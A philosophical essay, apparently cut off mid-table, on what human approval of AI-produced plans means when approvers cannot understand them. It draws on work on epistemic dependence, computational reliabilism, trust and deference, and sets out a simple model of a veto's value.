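# Approving outcomes that humans cannot comprehend: what oversight can mean when understanding is absent

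## What is a person doing when they approve something they cannot understand?

In many organisations, a computer system draws up a plan, writes software or recommends a decision, and nothing takes effect until a person with the authority to do so approves it. That person is the approver, or overseer. Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on this arrangement. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes reliance on human oversight and control as nearly universal in the governance of AI, and its examples include the European Union's AI Act and American federal policy.

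The arrangement makes obvious sense when the approver can follow the proposal. A senior engineer who signs off a junior colleague's drawings can read them, ask about a beam that looks too thin and send them back. AI systems increasingly produce work that the approver cannot examine in this way. The approver may lack the time or the training, or the work may be beyond any human's ability to examine. The value of their approval then depends partly on what approval involves and on what they have failed to understand.

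In a hypothetical case, the operator of a national power grid uses an AI system to write each day's operating plan, which sets which power stations run and at what output, which lines carry power between regions, and how much spare capacity is kept ready in case something fails. A duty engineer must approve the plan by six in the evening, or the operator uses an older, more expensive planning method. Tonight's plan leaves two cheap power stations idle in the south and keeps an unusual amount of spare capacity in the north-west. The engineer can read every number in the plan, but neither she nor any other engineer, inside or outside the company, can work out why the system produced this plan rather than another.

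Real cases already share some of these features. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* (February 2026) reports that AI systems have designed computer chips too complex for human engineers to understand. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, discusses Fields Medalist Terence Tao's remarks on proofs that an AI reaches as if by helicopter, so that mathematicians get the result without learning anything from the journey.

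OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar pressure inside an AI company. By mid-August, its research staff's AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little direction) were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour, whereas before June their total had been smaller than the humans'. These figures are the company's own and preliminary, and running time is a poor measure of useful work. The company writes that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Its researchers have not lost touch with what the agents do, since people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But the people who decide on deployment now rely on a growing amount of work done by agents. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects in *An Alien Mind* to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves".

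### Approval, belief and control

An approval is an act. When the grid engineer says yes, she puts the plan into effect. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, draws on an old distinction in the philosophy of language between words that succeed when the world comes to match them, such as an order, and words that succeed when they match the world, such as a report. The engineer's yes is of the first kind. It does not describe the plan, and it cannot be true or false.

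This is why a person who understands nothing about an output can satisfy a rule that requires only a yes or a no. Lumbroso describes much of what designers now call "human in the loop" as "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". His example is software that writes and runs code. Several such systems still ask users to allow or deny commands on their own machines, though the users have no realistic way to work out the consequences in the time available. He accepts that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. He objects to approving outputs whose grounds nobody could retrieve if they tried, such as the grid plan.

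Approving a proposal is also different from believing it is right. The engineer may doubt the plan and approve it anyway, because the fallback costs money and she has no specific objection. She may also think the plan is excellent and withhold her approval because a colleague has not finished the paperwork. Philosophers draw a related distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which roughly means being ready to reason and act on it. If the engineer accepts the plan because of where it came from, without following any of the reasons for it, she is deferring. The most accurate short description of what she does tonight is that she authorises the plan by deference. This leaves open whether her deference is reasonable. People often have good grounds for deferring to surgeons and pilots.

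Control is a separate matter. Manheim and Homewood, following research on company boards, define it as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". The engineer has some of this capacity, since she can stop the plan, but she has little power to constrain or reshape it because she cannot tell which changes would leave the rest of it sound. Manheim and Homewood use "oversight" more narrowly than most writers, to mean reviewing events afterwards and setting policy, so a yes or no before the event counts as control. They also warn that designers sometimes put a human into an automated process as a formality, without building the process to use that person's judgement.

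A person can control a system without understanding it, as a visitor with a hand on an emergency stop does. A retired grid engineer reading the plan at home might understand it but be unable to intervene. Manheim and Homewood nevertheless hold that oversight depends on understanding, because an overseer has to be able to detect failures. They ask for considerable knowledge, generally including the system's inputs and outputs, its components and their interactions, and how the whole responds to different kinds of change.

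### What understanding would require

The philosopher Catherine Elgin's definition fits this practical use. At a first approximation, she writes, an understanding is "an epistemic commitment to a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information". This information must be grounded in fact and responsive to reasons and evidence, and whoever holds it must be able to use it to draw nontrivial inferences, to argue and perhaps to act. *Understanding* (2026), a paper on how engineers justify confidence in automated systems, quotes the definition and notes that it resembles the standard description of an assurance case, the documented argument that a system is dependable enough for a given use.

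A person can know many facts without understanding them, because understanding requires that they be "systematically linked". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises facts from a textbook and knows a lot while seeming to understand very little. The grid engineer is in the same position. She can read every number in the plan, but she lacks what Elgin, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' article on *True Enough*, calls "an adeptness in using the information one has". If she understood the plan, she could say why the southern stations stand idle, predict how the plan would change if the wind dropped at four in the morning, and argue that the reserve in the north-west is too large. Explaining, predicting and challenging make a workable test of understanding, because an observer can ask her to do each one.

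For Elgin, the linked information only has to be true enough for the purpose. Astronomers treat planets as points with no size when they calculate orbits, and this does not weaken their understanding of the orbits. An approver might likewise understand a plan through a simplified picture of the grid with a dozen regions. But such a picture may not exist. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) discusses the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal that a person understands something to the extent that she has a compressed representation of it, a shorter description from which she can generate useful information. If the shape of the plan depends on thousands of small interactions, none of which can be left out, then the reasons for it cannot be compressed enough for a human mind to hold them.

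Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires the "commitment" in Elgin's definition. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, adapts a case about a university professor who rejects the theory of evolution on religious grounds, yet knows the evidence and teaches advanced evolution seminars that her colleagues admire. She seems to understand evolution without endorsing it. If Gordon is right, a person can understand something without being committed to it. This view is more useful for approval, because an approver ought to be able to understand a plan thoroughly and still turn it down.

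Feeling that one understands something is no substitute for understanding it. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel was reluctant to tie explanation to understanding, partly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the notion of understanding current in his day was subjective and rested on a feeling of familiarity. A fluent summary of the grid plan might well give the engineer that feeling and still leave her unable to answer any question about the plan.

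The loss is also social. *Why We Care About Understanding* argues that people care about understanding because it is a sign of robust competence and is easier to check than the competence itself. Asking a colleague a few questions about the drawings, for example, usually shows whether they know the job. An approver who cannot follow the answers loses this shortcut and needs some other reason to rely on the person or system that gave them.

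### How far out of reach the reasons are

The standard terms for this problem come from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who developed them for computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reproduce his two definitions. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Opacity is relative to a person and, in the basic definition, to a time, so the same computation can be opaque to an engineer and transparent to a programmer.

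Durán and Formanek treat the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, and they find two ways a person can fail to know them. She may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the machine generates and discards them faster than she can keep up. Or she may have a complete log but not enough time to check every step. They use "impossible" in the common-sense way, to mean beyond a human with finite time and mental capacity, whether or not it is logically possible. On this reading, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people.

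Durán and Formanek report Julian Newman's objection that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, because a well-designed program has a modular structure that lets people find and correct its errors. They reply that good engineering also creates opacity, since it deliberately hides lower-level details from the programmer. Newman's remedy also assumes that people wrote the software in parts with known functions, but a trained neural network's output emerges from billions of calculations over weighted inputs rather than from such parts.

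Opacity and lack of understanding overlap but are not the same. Humphreys defines opacity in terms of knowing all the relevant steps, while Elgin defines understanding as a grasp of how things connect, which can be approximate. A forecaster who has never followed the arithmetic inside a weather model may understand the storm it predicts very well. A student may check each line of a long proof and still not see why the theorem holds.

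It matters a great deal how hard it would be for the approver to gain the missing understanding. The mildest obstacle is lack of time. A user who must allow or deny a command could often work out what it does in an hour, so more staff or a later deadline would help. Schliesser includes time in his paraphrase of Humphreys, which defines opacity as the responsible person's inability to survey the steps in time. He suggests treating opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the effort of inspecting it.

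In other cases the approver does not understand the matter but somebody else does. Lumbroso describes delegating an entire mobile application to AI systems without knowing the programming language, the architecture or the platform's conventions. He could test whether each function he had asked for worked. He could also read and dispute the reasons given for the technical choices, but only someone with training he lacked could verify them. This is a single self-reported episode, which Lumbroso offers as an illustration and not as evidence. Ministers, judges and hospital managers are familiar with the same position, and their remedy is to ask an expert.

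The grid engineer has no expert to call, because hers is a case of essential opacity, in which no unaided human being can understand the reasons. Still, Schliesser allows that, with time and effort, people might reverse-engineer some of what the machine did. At a quarter to six, the engineer may not be able to tell whether she could follow the plan after another week's work or whether nobody ever will.

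### What it is that the approver fails to understand

"She does not understand it" can also mean that she does not understand the system that made the proposal. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* distinguishes the inner workings of AI systems, which even the best experts cannot follow, from their outputs, which are often easy to understand. Some of its concerns arise when the outputs themselves become incomprehensible. Opaque workings alone are not unique to machines. As Schliesser observes, human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and people approve a colleague's drawings without knowing how the colleague's brain works.

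People ask a colleague for the reasons behind a particular proposal, which are different from the workings of whatever produced it. The engineer might know that the planning software searches for the cheapest plan that meets a list of safety limits, and even know the mathematics of the search, but still have no idea why it produced this plan tonight.

The consequences of a decision are separate from both. She can run the plan through a simulator to see whether the voltage holds when a large power station fails, even if she has no idea why the plan looks as it does. Conversely, voters may understand a government's reasons for a new tax without knowing what its effects will be in ten years.

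Finally, an approver may foresee the consequences and be unable to say whether they are good. Suppose the plan makes a national blackout less likely and local power cuts in the north-west more likely. The engineer can state both effects precisely, but she cannot use a simulator to determine whether the trade-off is fair, and her engineering training gives her no special authority to judge it.

An approver can understand one of these matters well and another not at all. In the grid case, specialists can explain in general terms how the planning software works, but nobody can give the reasons for tonight's plan. The engineer can foresee the plan's consequences only for the faults and weather she thinks to try in the simulator. She can easily judge most of those consequences, because almost everyone wants the lights to stay on at a lower price. She approves the plan based on the parts she can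 see and defers on the rest.

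## Can trust be justified without understanding?

Long before AI systems produced judgements that people could not follow, philosophers asked whether it is reasonable to defer to such judgements from doctors, mechanics and physicists. Some of their arguments also apply to the grid engineer and her plan, but others require that at least one person understands the judgement.

### Relying on other people's reasons

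Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine what it would take to collect the evidence for any one of them, but he could never do it for all of them. Life is too short, and much of the evidence is available only to people with long training.

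To explain how such beliefs can be rational, Hardwig imagines two people, A and B. A has evidence for a claim, while B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too. For instance, a patient who cannot read her own heartbeat trace may still have plenty of evidence that her cardiologist has done the necessary examination and knows how to interpret the results.

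Hardwig counts B's belief, held on A's word, as rationally justified even though B has not carried out the inquiry, might never become competent to do so, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. He gives his own belief in relativity as an example, because his "losing struggle with freshman calculus" suggests to him that he could never understand the evidence, however hard he tried. If such beliefs were not justified, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. He also rejects the advice to think for oneself about everything, because people who followed it would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

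All four of B's handicaps apply to the grid engineer. Hardwig says that B's reasons are evidence that A knows what he is talking about, but add nothing to the case for the claim itself. B may rely on C, who vouches for A, but the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. The engineer does not obviously meet this condition, because no person is at the end of the chain when she relies on the planning system. The system itself might fill that role, if computing a plan from measurements counts as having good reasons. Hardwig was writing about people and did not consider this possibility.

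It is also hard for B to tell whether A has good reasons. Hardwig defines experts by their sustained and systematic inquiry into a subject rather than by the truth of their views, because it is often impossible to say whose views are true. People know roughly what a cardiologist's training consists of and why it tends to produce sound diagnoses, but they know much less about what training does to a neural network. Its developers adjusted it until its outputs scored well on many examples, which does not establish that it considers what an expert would. The engineer therefore needs more direct evidence that the system gets its plans right.

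Hardwig later put more weight on character. In a 1991 paper, he calls the trustworthiness of the members of a research community "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge" (quoted in Koskinen 2023, *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*). In a large collaboration, no single researcher has the full justification for the result, so researchers have to trust their colleagues. They have to trust their colleagues' honesty as well as their competence, because a competent colleague can still fabricate data.

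### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig admits that a layperson who questions an expert will catch only the more obvious quacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examines the harder case of a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to choose, by assessing the issue oneself or by assessing the reliability of the people testifying. Goldman takes the second, because a novice has little hope of settling a question on which trained people differ. He identifies five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise, signs of interest or bias, and track records. The engineer would face this problem if the company bought two planning systems that recommended different plans. The same evidence also bears on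 whether to rely on a single system.

A novice usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true. She can still watch a debate and notice who answers objections and who evades them, and Goldman allows that this may be an indirect sign of expertise. The sign is uncertain even among people, because some are simply good debaters. It is weaker for language models, whose developers train them to produce fluent and relevant text. A planning system may offer no arguments at all, and if a language model supplies arguments for the system's plan, their fluency is poor evidence that the plan is sound.

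Goldman argues that agreement among experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views with some independence. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. New evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A follower will agree with the guru in either case, so the ratio is one and the odds do not change, however many followers there are. No human expert can independently agree with the reasons for the grid plan. Other AI systems might produce the same plan, but that helps only if they do not share the first system's errors.

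Academic degrees and professional licences are appraisals by qualified judges. A medical licence is informative partly because the examiners understand medicine and can tell a good answer from a lucky one. Examiners can't assess the planning system's reasons in that way, but they can measure its results and inspect how its developer built and tested it. Tests designed for people may mislead them, because a person who passes a written examination usually has wider competence than the examination tests, and an AI system with the same mark may not.

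To detect bias, a novice might ask who pays the expert. An AI system has no salary to protect, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) mentions freedom from social and economic pressure as a possible advantage over human authorities. But the developer wants to sell the system, and training may have rewarded something other than what the buyer wants. If training gave low cost more weight than the operator would, every plan might slightly favour cheaper options. The engineer would find this bias harder to discover than a consultant's shareholdings.

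Track records carry over best. Goldman points out that anyone may later be able to check a prediction that only experts can assess today. A novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. Similarly, the engineer can see whether the lights stayed on after last night's plan without knowing the reasons for it. But she cannot see whether a different plan would have been cheaper or safer, and how strongly a run of successes supports the next plan is a separate statistical question.

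When nobody can follow an AI's reasoning, the usable evidence is therefore mostly its results and how people built and tested it. A novice can use the same kinds of evidence to judge a human expert, but she can also expect that the expert could give sound reasons to a colleague. Without that expectation, trust in the AI has to depend almost entirely on results and testing.

### Reliability in place of reasons

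Goldman's reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. He illustrates this with an espresso machine, in an example that Durán and Formanek quote. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a lucky good cup from an unreliable machine doesn't make another one likely. The person drinking the coffee benefits from the machine's reliability whether or not they know how it works.

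Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations under the name *computational reliabilism*. They regard most such computations as essentially opaque, so in their view researchers could justify almost none of their simulation results if someone first had to survey every step. They conclude that the justification must come from outside the simulation. On their account, a researcher who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified in believing it.

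Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification establishes that a program correctly solves the mathematical model it implements, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. Another source is the history of successful and failed implementations, from which programmers learn which techniques to reuse and which to avoid. A third is expert knowledge, though they consider it rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. The last is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several models with different structures and look for results that appear in all of them.

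Their example of robustness analysis is a comparison by Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the territory into cells and modelled the movement of people between them. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the cell-based model the disease reached a larger part of the population, by 5 to 10 per cent. Ajelli and colleagues attributed this difference to the cell-based model's assumption that people mix evenly. The comparison therefore supports the predicted timing of the epidemic better than its predicted size. Support for the timing is also limited, because both simulations started from the same initial conditions and would have shared any mistake in them.

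*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and defines the two rival kinds of justification. Under *transparency*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way. Under *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing the output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using what Durán calls reliability indicators. He follows Elgin in taking "true" to mean adequate for the purpose.

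He illustrates the difference with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A defender of transparency would justify their belief in the drug by pointing to the system's map of relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, which shows, for example, that baricitinib inhibits a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. A reliabilist would point to the search method's success in other work, the biological knowledge in the system and other scientists' scrutiny of the result.

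Durán treats reliability as a propensity, or tendency, so a count of past successes cannot establish it on its own. A reliable algorithm would usually give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not arisen yet. A planning system might have produced three hundred good plans, all in mild weather, and still be unreliable in a storm.

He sorts the indicators into three types. *Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates, how developers collected the data, which architecture they chose and how well the system handles data unlike its training examples. His example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors led to overdoses. Its makers had tested it too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from harming a patient. An assessor could have recognised these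 signs of unreliability without tracing how the program reached a particular dose.

*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns the link between the algorithm and established knowledge. Durán asks whether the algorithm's makers built accepted theories and concepts into it, and whether people with relevant expertise took part. He imagines a twin of BenevolentAI that arrives at a drug by data analysis alone, without a model of disease. He argues that researchers should not take the twin's suggestion at face value, though they could come to believe it after clinical trials. This kind of indicator will often be missing where AI systems go furthest beyond human knowledge, because there may be no accepted theory to build in.

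The *social construction of reliability* covers debate, replication and testing by the communities that have to accept or reject the outputs. After the announcement about baricitinib, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, such as herpes. The team behind the finding largely accepted the concern, and the debate clarified which patients the recommendation covered. Durán's other example is a neural network that predicted a low risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care that different patients received, while physicians expected predictions based on the same care for everyone. A doctor who took "low risk" to mean "needs less care" would have drawn a dangerous conclusion.

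Durán does not consider any single indicator sufficient. He also concedes that he has not settled how much weight each should have or what to do when they conflict. An approver who adopts his theory therefore knows what kind of evidence to ask for, but not how much is enough.

### What accuracy leaves out

Durán's main example of an accurate algorithm that nobody should believe is a face classifier. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network used facial traits, such as the distance between the eyes and the curvature of the mouth, to label each person "criminal" or "non-criminal".

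The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This means that if one draws a photograph at random from each group, the network gives the "criminal" one the higher score about 95 times in 100. Durán misreads the score as the proportion of photographs classified correctly. The result is still impressive, and Wu and Zhang took some care over it. They retrained the network on randomly assigned labels to see whether it would appear to succeed when there was nothing to find, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about chance level. They also tried to account for differences in lighting, camera angle and clothing. They then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

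Durán mainly objects that the network's success in sorting photographs does not justify the belief that a particular person is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on what they did and on the laws where they did it. Wu and Zhang did not connect their two categories to established research on crime, criminal psychology or the social conditions in which people break the law. In Durán's terms, their classifier has some indicators of technical performance and almost none from scientific practice. He adds that developers can raise measured accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and doubts that the result would hold up on a larger, more diverse set of photographs.

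Using the classifier outside the study would create a further problem. Suppose, for illustration, that it correctly labels 90 per cent of each group. In the original collection, with about 730 "criminals" among 1,850 people, roughly 85 per cent of the people it labels criminal would be in that group. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 criminals, it would correctly label 90 of them and wrongly label 990 other people as criminals. Only about 8 per cent of the people it labelled criminal would be criminals, so anyone who trusted those labels would usually be wrong, even though the classifier would be no worse at telling the groups apart.

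The example is a less clear argument for reliability over transparency. Durán contends that the network's inner functions cannot justify its outputs, because those functions produced the outputs and the argument would be circular. But he acknowledges that a defender of transparency could reply that an explanation would expose the network's use of irrelevant features. An approver who learned that the verdict depended on the curve of a suspect's mouth would have an excellent reason to reject it. Durán says he draws no conclusion from the example about the overall merits of either approach. The example does establish that an approver needs to know more than an accuracy figure, in particular what the figure measured and on whom.

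### Reliable for which cases, and on whose evidence?

Critics of reliabilism have long raised the generality problem, which is that any single output belongs to many classes. Tonight's grid plan is one of the system's plans, one of its winter plans and one of the few that leave two southern stations idle. The system's plans might succeed 99.9 per cent of the time overall but far less often when they are unusual. If the engineer judges tonight's plan by too broad a class, the success rate may hide the risk she faces, but if the class contains only tonight's plan, she has no past evidence to use.

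Durán requires reliability over an "appropriate range of cases", a phrase he takes from the philosopher William Alston, but he offers no general rule for finding that range. He recognises that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. Its reported success in the United States, which was sometimes exaggerated, did not carry over to South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its outputs came close to the judgement of local clinicians. Although this disagreement does not prove the system wrong, it does mean that a hospital in Copenhagen could not trust the system simply because a hospital in New York did.

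In practice, an approver can respond to the generality problem by using a class that she can recognise before she decides, that includes the features likely to affect success, and for which somebody has evidence. It need not be the only correct class. For the engineer, it might be winter plans with high reserves. She may still leave out a feature that matters, and the risk is greater with an opaque system because she does not know which features affect its behaviour.

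Another dispute is about whether an approver must know that the system is reliable. Traditional reliabilists say no. On their view, a child who learns from an algebra textbook that two and two make four is justified in believing it because algebra is a reliable method, even if the child can't defend it. Similarly, if two engineers have identical information but one works with a reliable planning system and the other with an unreliable one, only the first is justified in believing that her plan is sound, although neither can tell whether her system is reliable. An organisation that wants to know whether an approval was reasonable will find this unhelpful, because both engineers did the same thing.

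Durán and Formanek try to resolve this difficulty in two steps. First, a researcher can know something by relying on a reliable simulation, without having to justify the method beforehand. Second, if she claims that a particular procedure for verifying the simulation is reliable, she must give reasons for that claim. This second step brings back what they call the JJ-principle, the requirement that a method must be justified before it can yield justified beliefs, but only for claims about verification. Without it, they could not explain why scientists test their simulations.

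The reasons for trusting one procedure may depend on another. A simulation that begins from a random distribution can mislead if the program generating the random numbers is faulty, so someone must check that program too, and then the method used to check it. Durán and Formanek say they cannot tell where this chain ends. Hardwig's layperson has much the same problem when she relies on one doctor to recommend another. In practice, people stop checking when they reach a method with independent support, such as a piece of mathematics or a direct measurement.

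This also helps when, as with tonight's plan, nobody at the end of Hardwig's chain has the reasons. If engineers have tested the system properly, some of them have evidence that it usually produces sound plans, and the approver can have good reasons to believe that they have it. Her trust can then be justified in the same way as a patient's, provided that her belief is about the system's reliability and she treats tonight's plan as one of the cases it covers.

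### Trust and mere reliance

The approver in this picture depends on a machine and on the people who tested it, and many philosophers think these are different kinds of dependence. Koskinen reports that Annette Baier distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. Someone whose shelf collapses under their books has relied on it and been disappointed, but if the carpenter sold them the shelf knowing the wood was rotten, he has betrayed them. Trust in Baier's sense is an attitude towards someone who is capable of goodwill and can answer for what they do.

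C. Thi Nguyen defends a looser notion of trust. According to Koskinen, he argues that one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude, which people can take towards objects, as a climber does towards a rope. A climber who has stopped thinking about the rope does seem to be doing more than betting that it will hold. But Nguyen's account describes the climber's state of mind, which could be the same if the rope were frayed. Koskinen is interested in when a responsible person is entitled to depend on an instrument.

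Koskinen draws on the distinction to argue against Durán and Formanek. Many philosophers of science hold that modern research depends on trust in the full moral sense. Scientists cannot repeat all of their colleagues' work, so they trust them not to cheat, cut corners or steal ideas. They also trust them to make acceptable value judgements, for example about which risks of error to run. Peer review and documentation reduce the need for this trust, but they too depend on honest reviewers and records. On the same view, a scientist may use an instrument she does not understand as long as somebody understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust, just as a person crossing a bridge trusts the engineers.

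Koskinen argues that essential opacity breaks this arrangement because no developer or user fully understands how the system reaches its results. She illustrates the danger with a printed patch designed by Tom Brown and colleagues. Image classifiers label a scene as a toaster wherever the patch is placed and whatever else is in the picture. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but could miss an equally serious error that was less absurd. Koskinen thinks that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists test such systems, but that their account covers only reliance, not responsibility.

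An obvious reply is that human minds are opaque too, but Koskinen answers that a scientist's private thought processes do not count as the justification for her claims. However she came by an idea, she must justify it publicly, in a form others can examine. Koskinen therefore does not object when an AI system merely suggests a hypothesis and people establish it by other means, as when a drug it suggests goes on to clinical trials. She worries about cases in which the only justification for a claim is that the system produced it.

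Durán and Formanek could also reply that people can take responsibility for the tests and the conditions of use even if nobody understands the computation. This would cover many cases. If the developer of the grid software hides a failed test, for example, the engineer can rightly feel betrayed and her company can hold the developer to account. But it would not cover value judgements that nobody made. Suppose the trained system's decisions regularly cause more local power cuts in the north-west but lower the risk of a national blackout. The testers may report this pattern if they think to look for it, and the company can then endorse or change it. Until then, nobody has chosen the trade-off or can explain why it is acceptable.

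Koskinen concludes that philosophers currently lack a satisfactory account of how AI-based science fits with trust among scientists. She does not conclude that scientists should stop using these systems, and her argument leaves open that relying on a well-tested one can be reasonable. "Justified trust" in a machine only has to mean reasonable reliance of this kind. Her argument also shows that such reliance cannot replace trust in people, because the evidence about the machine depends on their honesty.

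### Should a better judge's verdict replace one's own?

If the engineer has good grounds to think that the system judges plans better than she does, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion when it differs. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a human authority's judgement should *preempt* one's own reasons, replacing them rather than adding to them. Lange formulates the corresponding position for machines, *AI preemptionism*, in which a user treats the output of a recognised artificial authority as a reason that replaces her own reasons for or against a claim.

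The main argument for preemption starts from track records. Suppose the system is right on 95 per cent of a long series of yes-or-no questions and the engineer on 80 per cent, with independent errors. They will disagree on 23 questions in every 100, and the system will be right on 19 of those. If she always follows the system, she will be right 95 per cent of the time. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen without any special insight, she will be right 87.5 per cent of the time. Overruling it in any share of the disagreements chosen this way makes her less accurate than always following it.

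The calculation holds only if she has no special insight into which disagreements to overrule. If she has just heard by telephone that a storm has damaged a transmission line, and she knows that the system receives no such reports, then the 95 per cent figure does not apply to tonight's question. She may have good reason to overrule the system even though its decisions are generally better than hers.

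Lange gives three reasons why preemption is riskier with AI than with human authorities. First, a system's general success may lead users to wrongly assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Second, AI systems can shape what people see and believe, and they lack the hesitation and visible incoherence that sometimes reveal a bad human adviser. Third, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons in favour of an AI's unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons about the patient, whereas a human colleague could usually supply some. The claim about hesitation depends on the system's design, since some systems report how uncertain they are. The first and third concerns apply fairly directly to the grid plan.

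His alternative is a *total evidence* view, on which the user weighs the AI's output together with her other reasons. She withholds or reconsiders her deference in any of four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

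Otherwise she defers. In practice, then, this view differs less from preemption than the definitions suggest. A supporter of preemption could accept most of the list as a description of when a system stops being an authority on the question. The sharpest disagreement is over the user's own reasons, which Lange still counts and a strict preemptionist sets aside.

The grid engineer could apply much of Lange's test without understanding the plan. She can find out which weather conditions the validation covered, read reports of past errors and check whether the system received the news about the damaged line. She would have more trouble finding a comparably reliable authority, because no human expert can assess the reasons for the plan. She must also stay skilled enough to recognise relevant news. Lange expects his approach to preserve such skills because it keeps people engaged, but he offers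 no evidence that people who defer by default stay alert. He also accepts that few current systems easily meet his standard for an artificial authority, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot be experts because expertise requires a relation to understanding that they do not have and intellectual abilities that they do not display. High predictive accuracy does not make up for this, so it cannot by itself oblige people to rely on a system's predictions. But when a person successfully appropriates an AI system, the two can form a hybrid that is both an expert and an authority, and the paper argues that questions about trust should concern this hybrid.

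Part of this dispute is about words. Lange would call a system an authority if it is in a better position to supply reliable information, whether or not it has beliefs or understands anything. People rely on thermometers without considering them experts on heat, and the engineer could likewise rely on a well-tested planner while denying that it has expertise. The more substantial question is what a person must contribute to the hybrid. A radiologist contributes a good deal if she knows when an imaging system tends to fail and combines its output with her knowledge of the patient. The grid engineer contributes her knowledge of the network and of the system's limits, but she cannot add to the reasons for tonight's plan.

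## What does approval add when the approver cannot tell good proposals from bad?

The grid engineer may have good reason to rely on the planning system and still be unable to tell whether tonight's plan is one of its rare failures. Her company requires her approval so that someone can stop a bad plan. The value of this requirement depends on which plans she stops, and a little algebra shows exactly how.

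### The value of a veto

Suppose that a share *p* of the system's plans are good and the rest are bad. When the company carries out a good plan, it gains an amount *G* compared with the older planning method, and when it carries out a bad one, it loses an amount *L*. If the engineer rejects a plan, the company falls back on the older method and neither gains nor loses. An approver who says yes to everything therefore earns the company, on an average night,

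*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Now suppose the engineer rejects a share *d* of the bad plans and a share *f* of the good ones. Every bad plan she stops saves the company *L*, and every good plan she stops costs it *G*. Compared with approving everything, her veto adds

(1 − *p*)*dL* − *pfG*

She discriminates if *d* is larger than *f*. If she cannot discriminate, she rejects the same share of good and bad plans, and the average result is the result of approving everything multiplied by the share of plans she approves. She would therefore do better to approve every plan when approving everything is profitable, because each rejection gives up some profit on average, and to reject every plan when it loses money. She can match the better of these two rules but never beat it, and neither rule needs a person to apply it.

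Suppose 99 in 100 plans for the grid are good, a good plan gains one unit of money, and a bad plan causes a blackout and loses 50 units.

| Approver | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Average result per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0.49 |
| Rejects one plan in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 0.44 |
| Discriminates fairly well | 60% | 5% | 0.74 |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 0.99 |
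| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |

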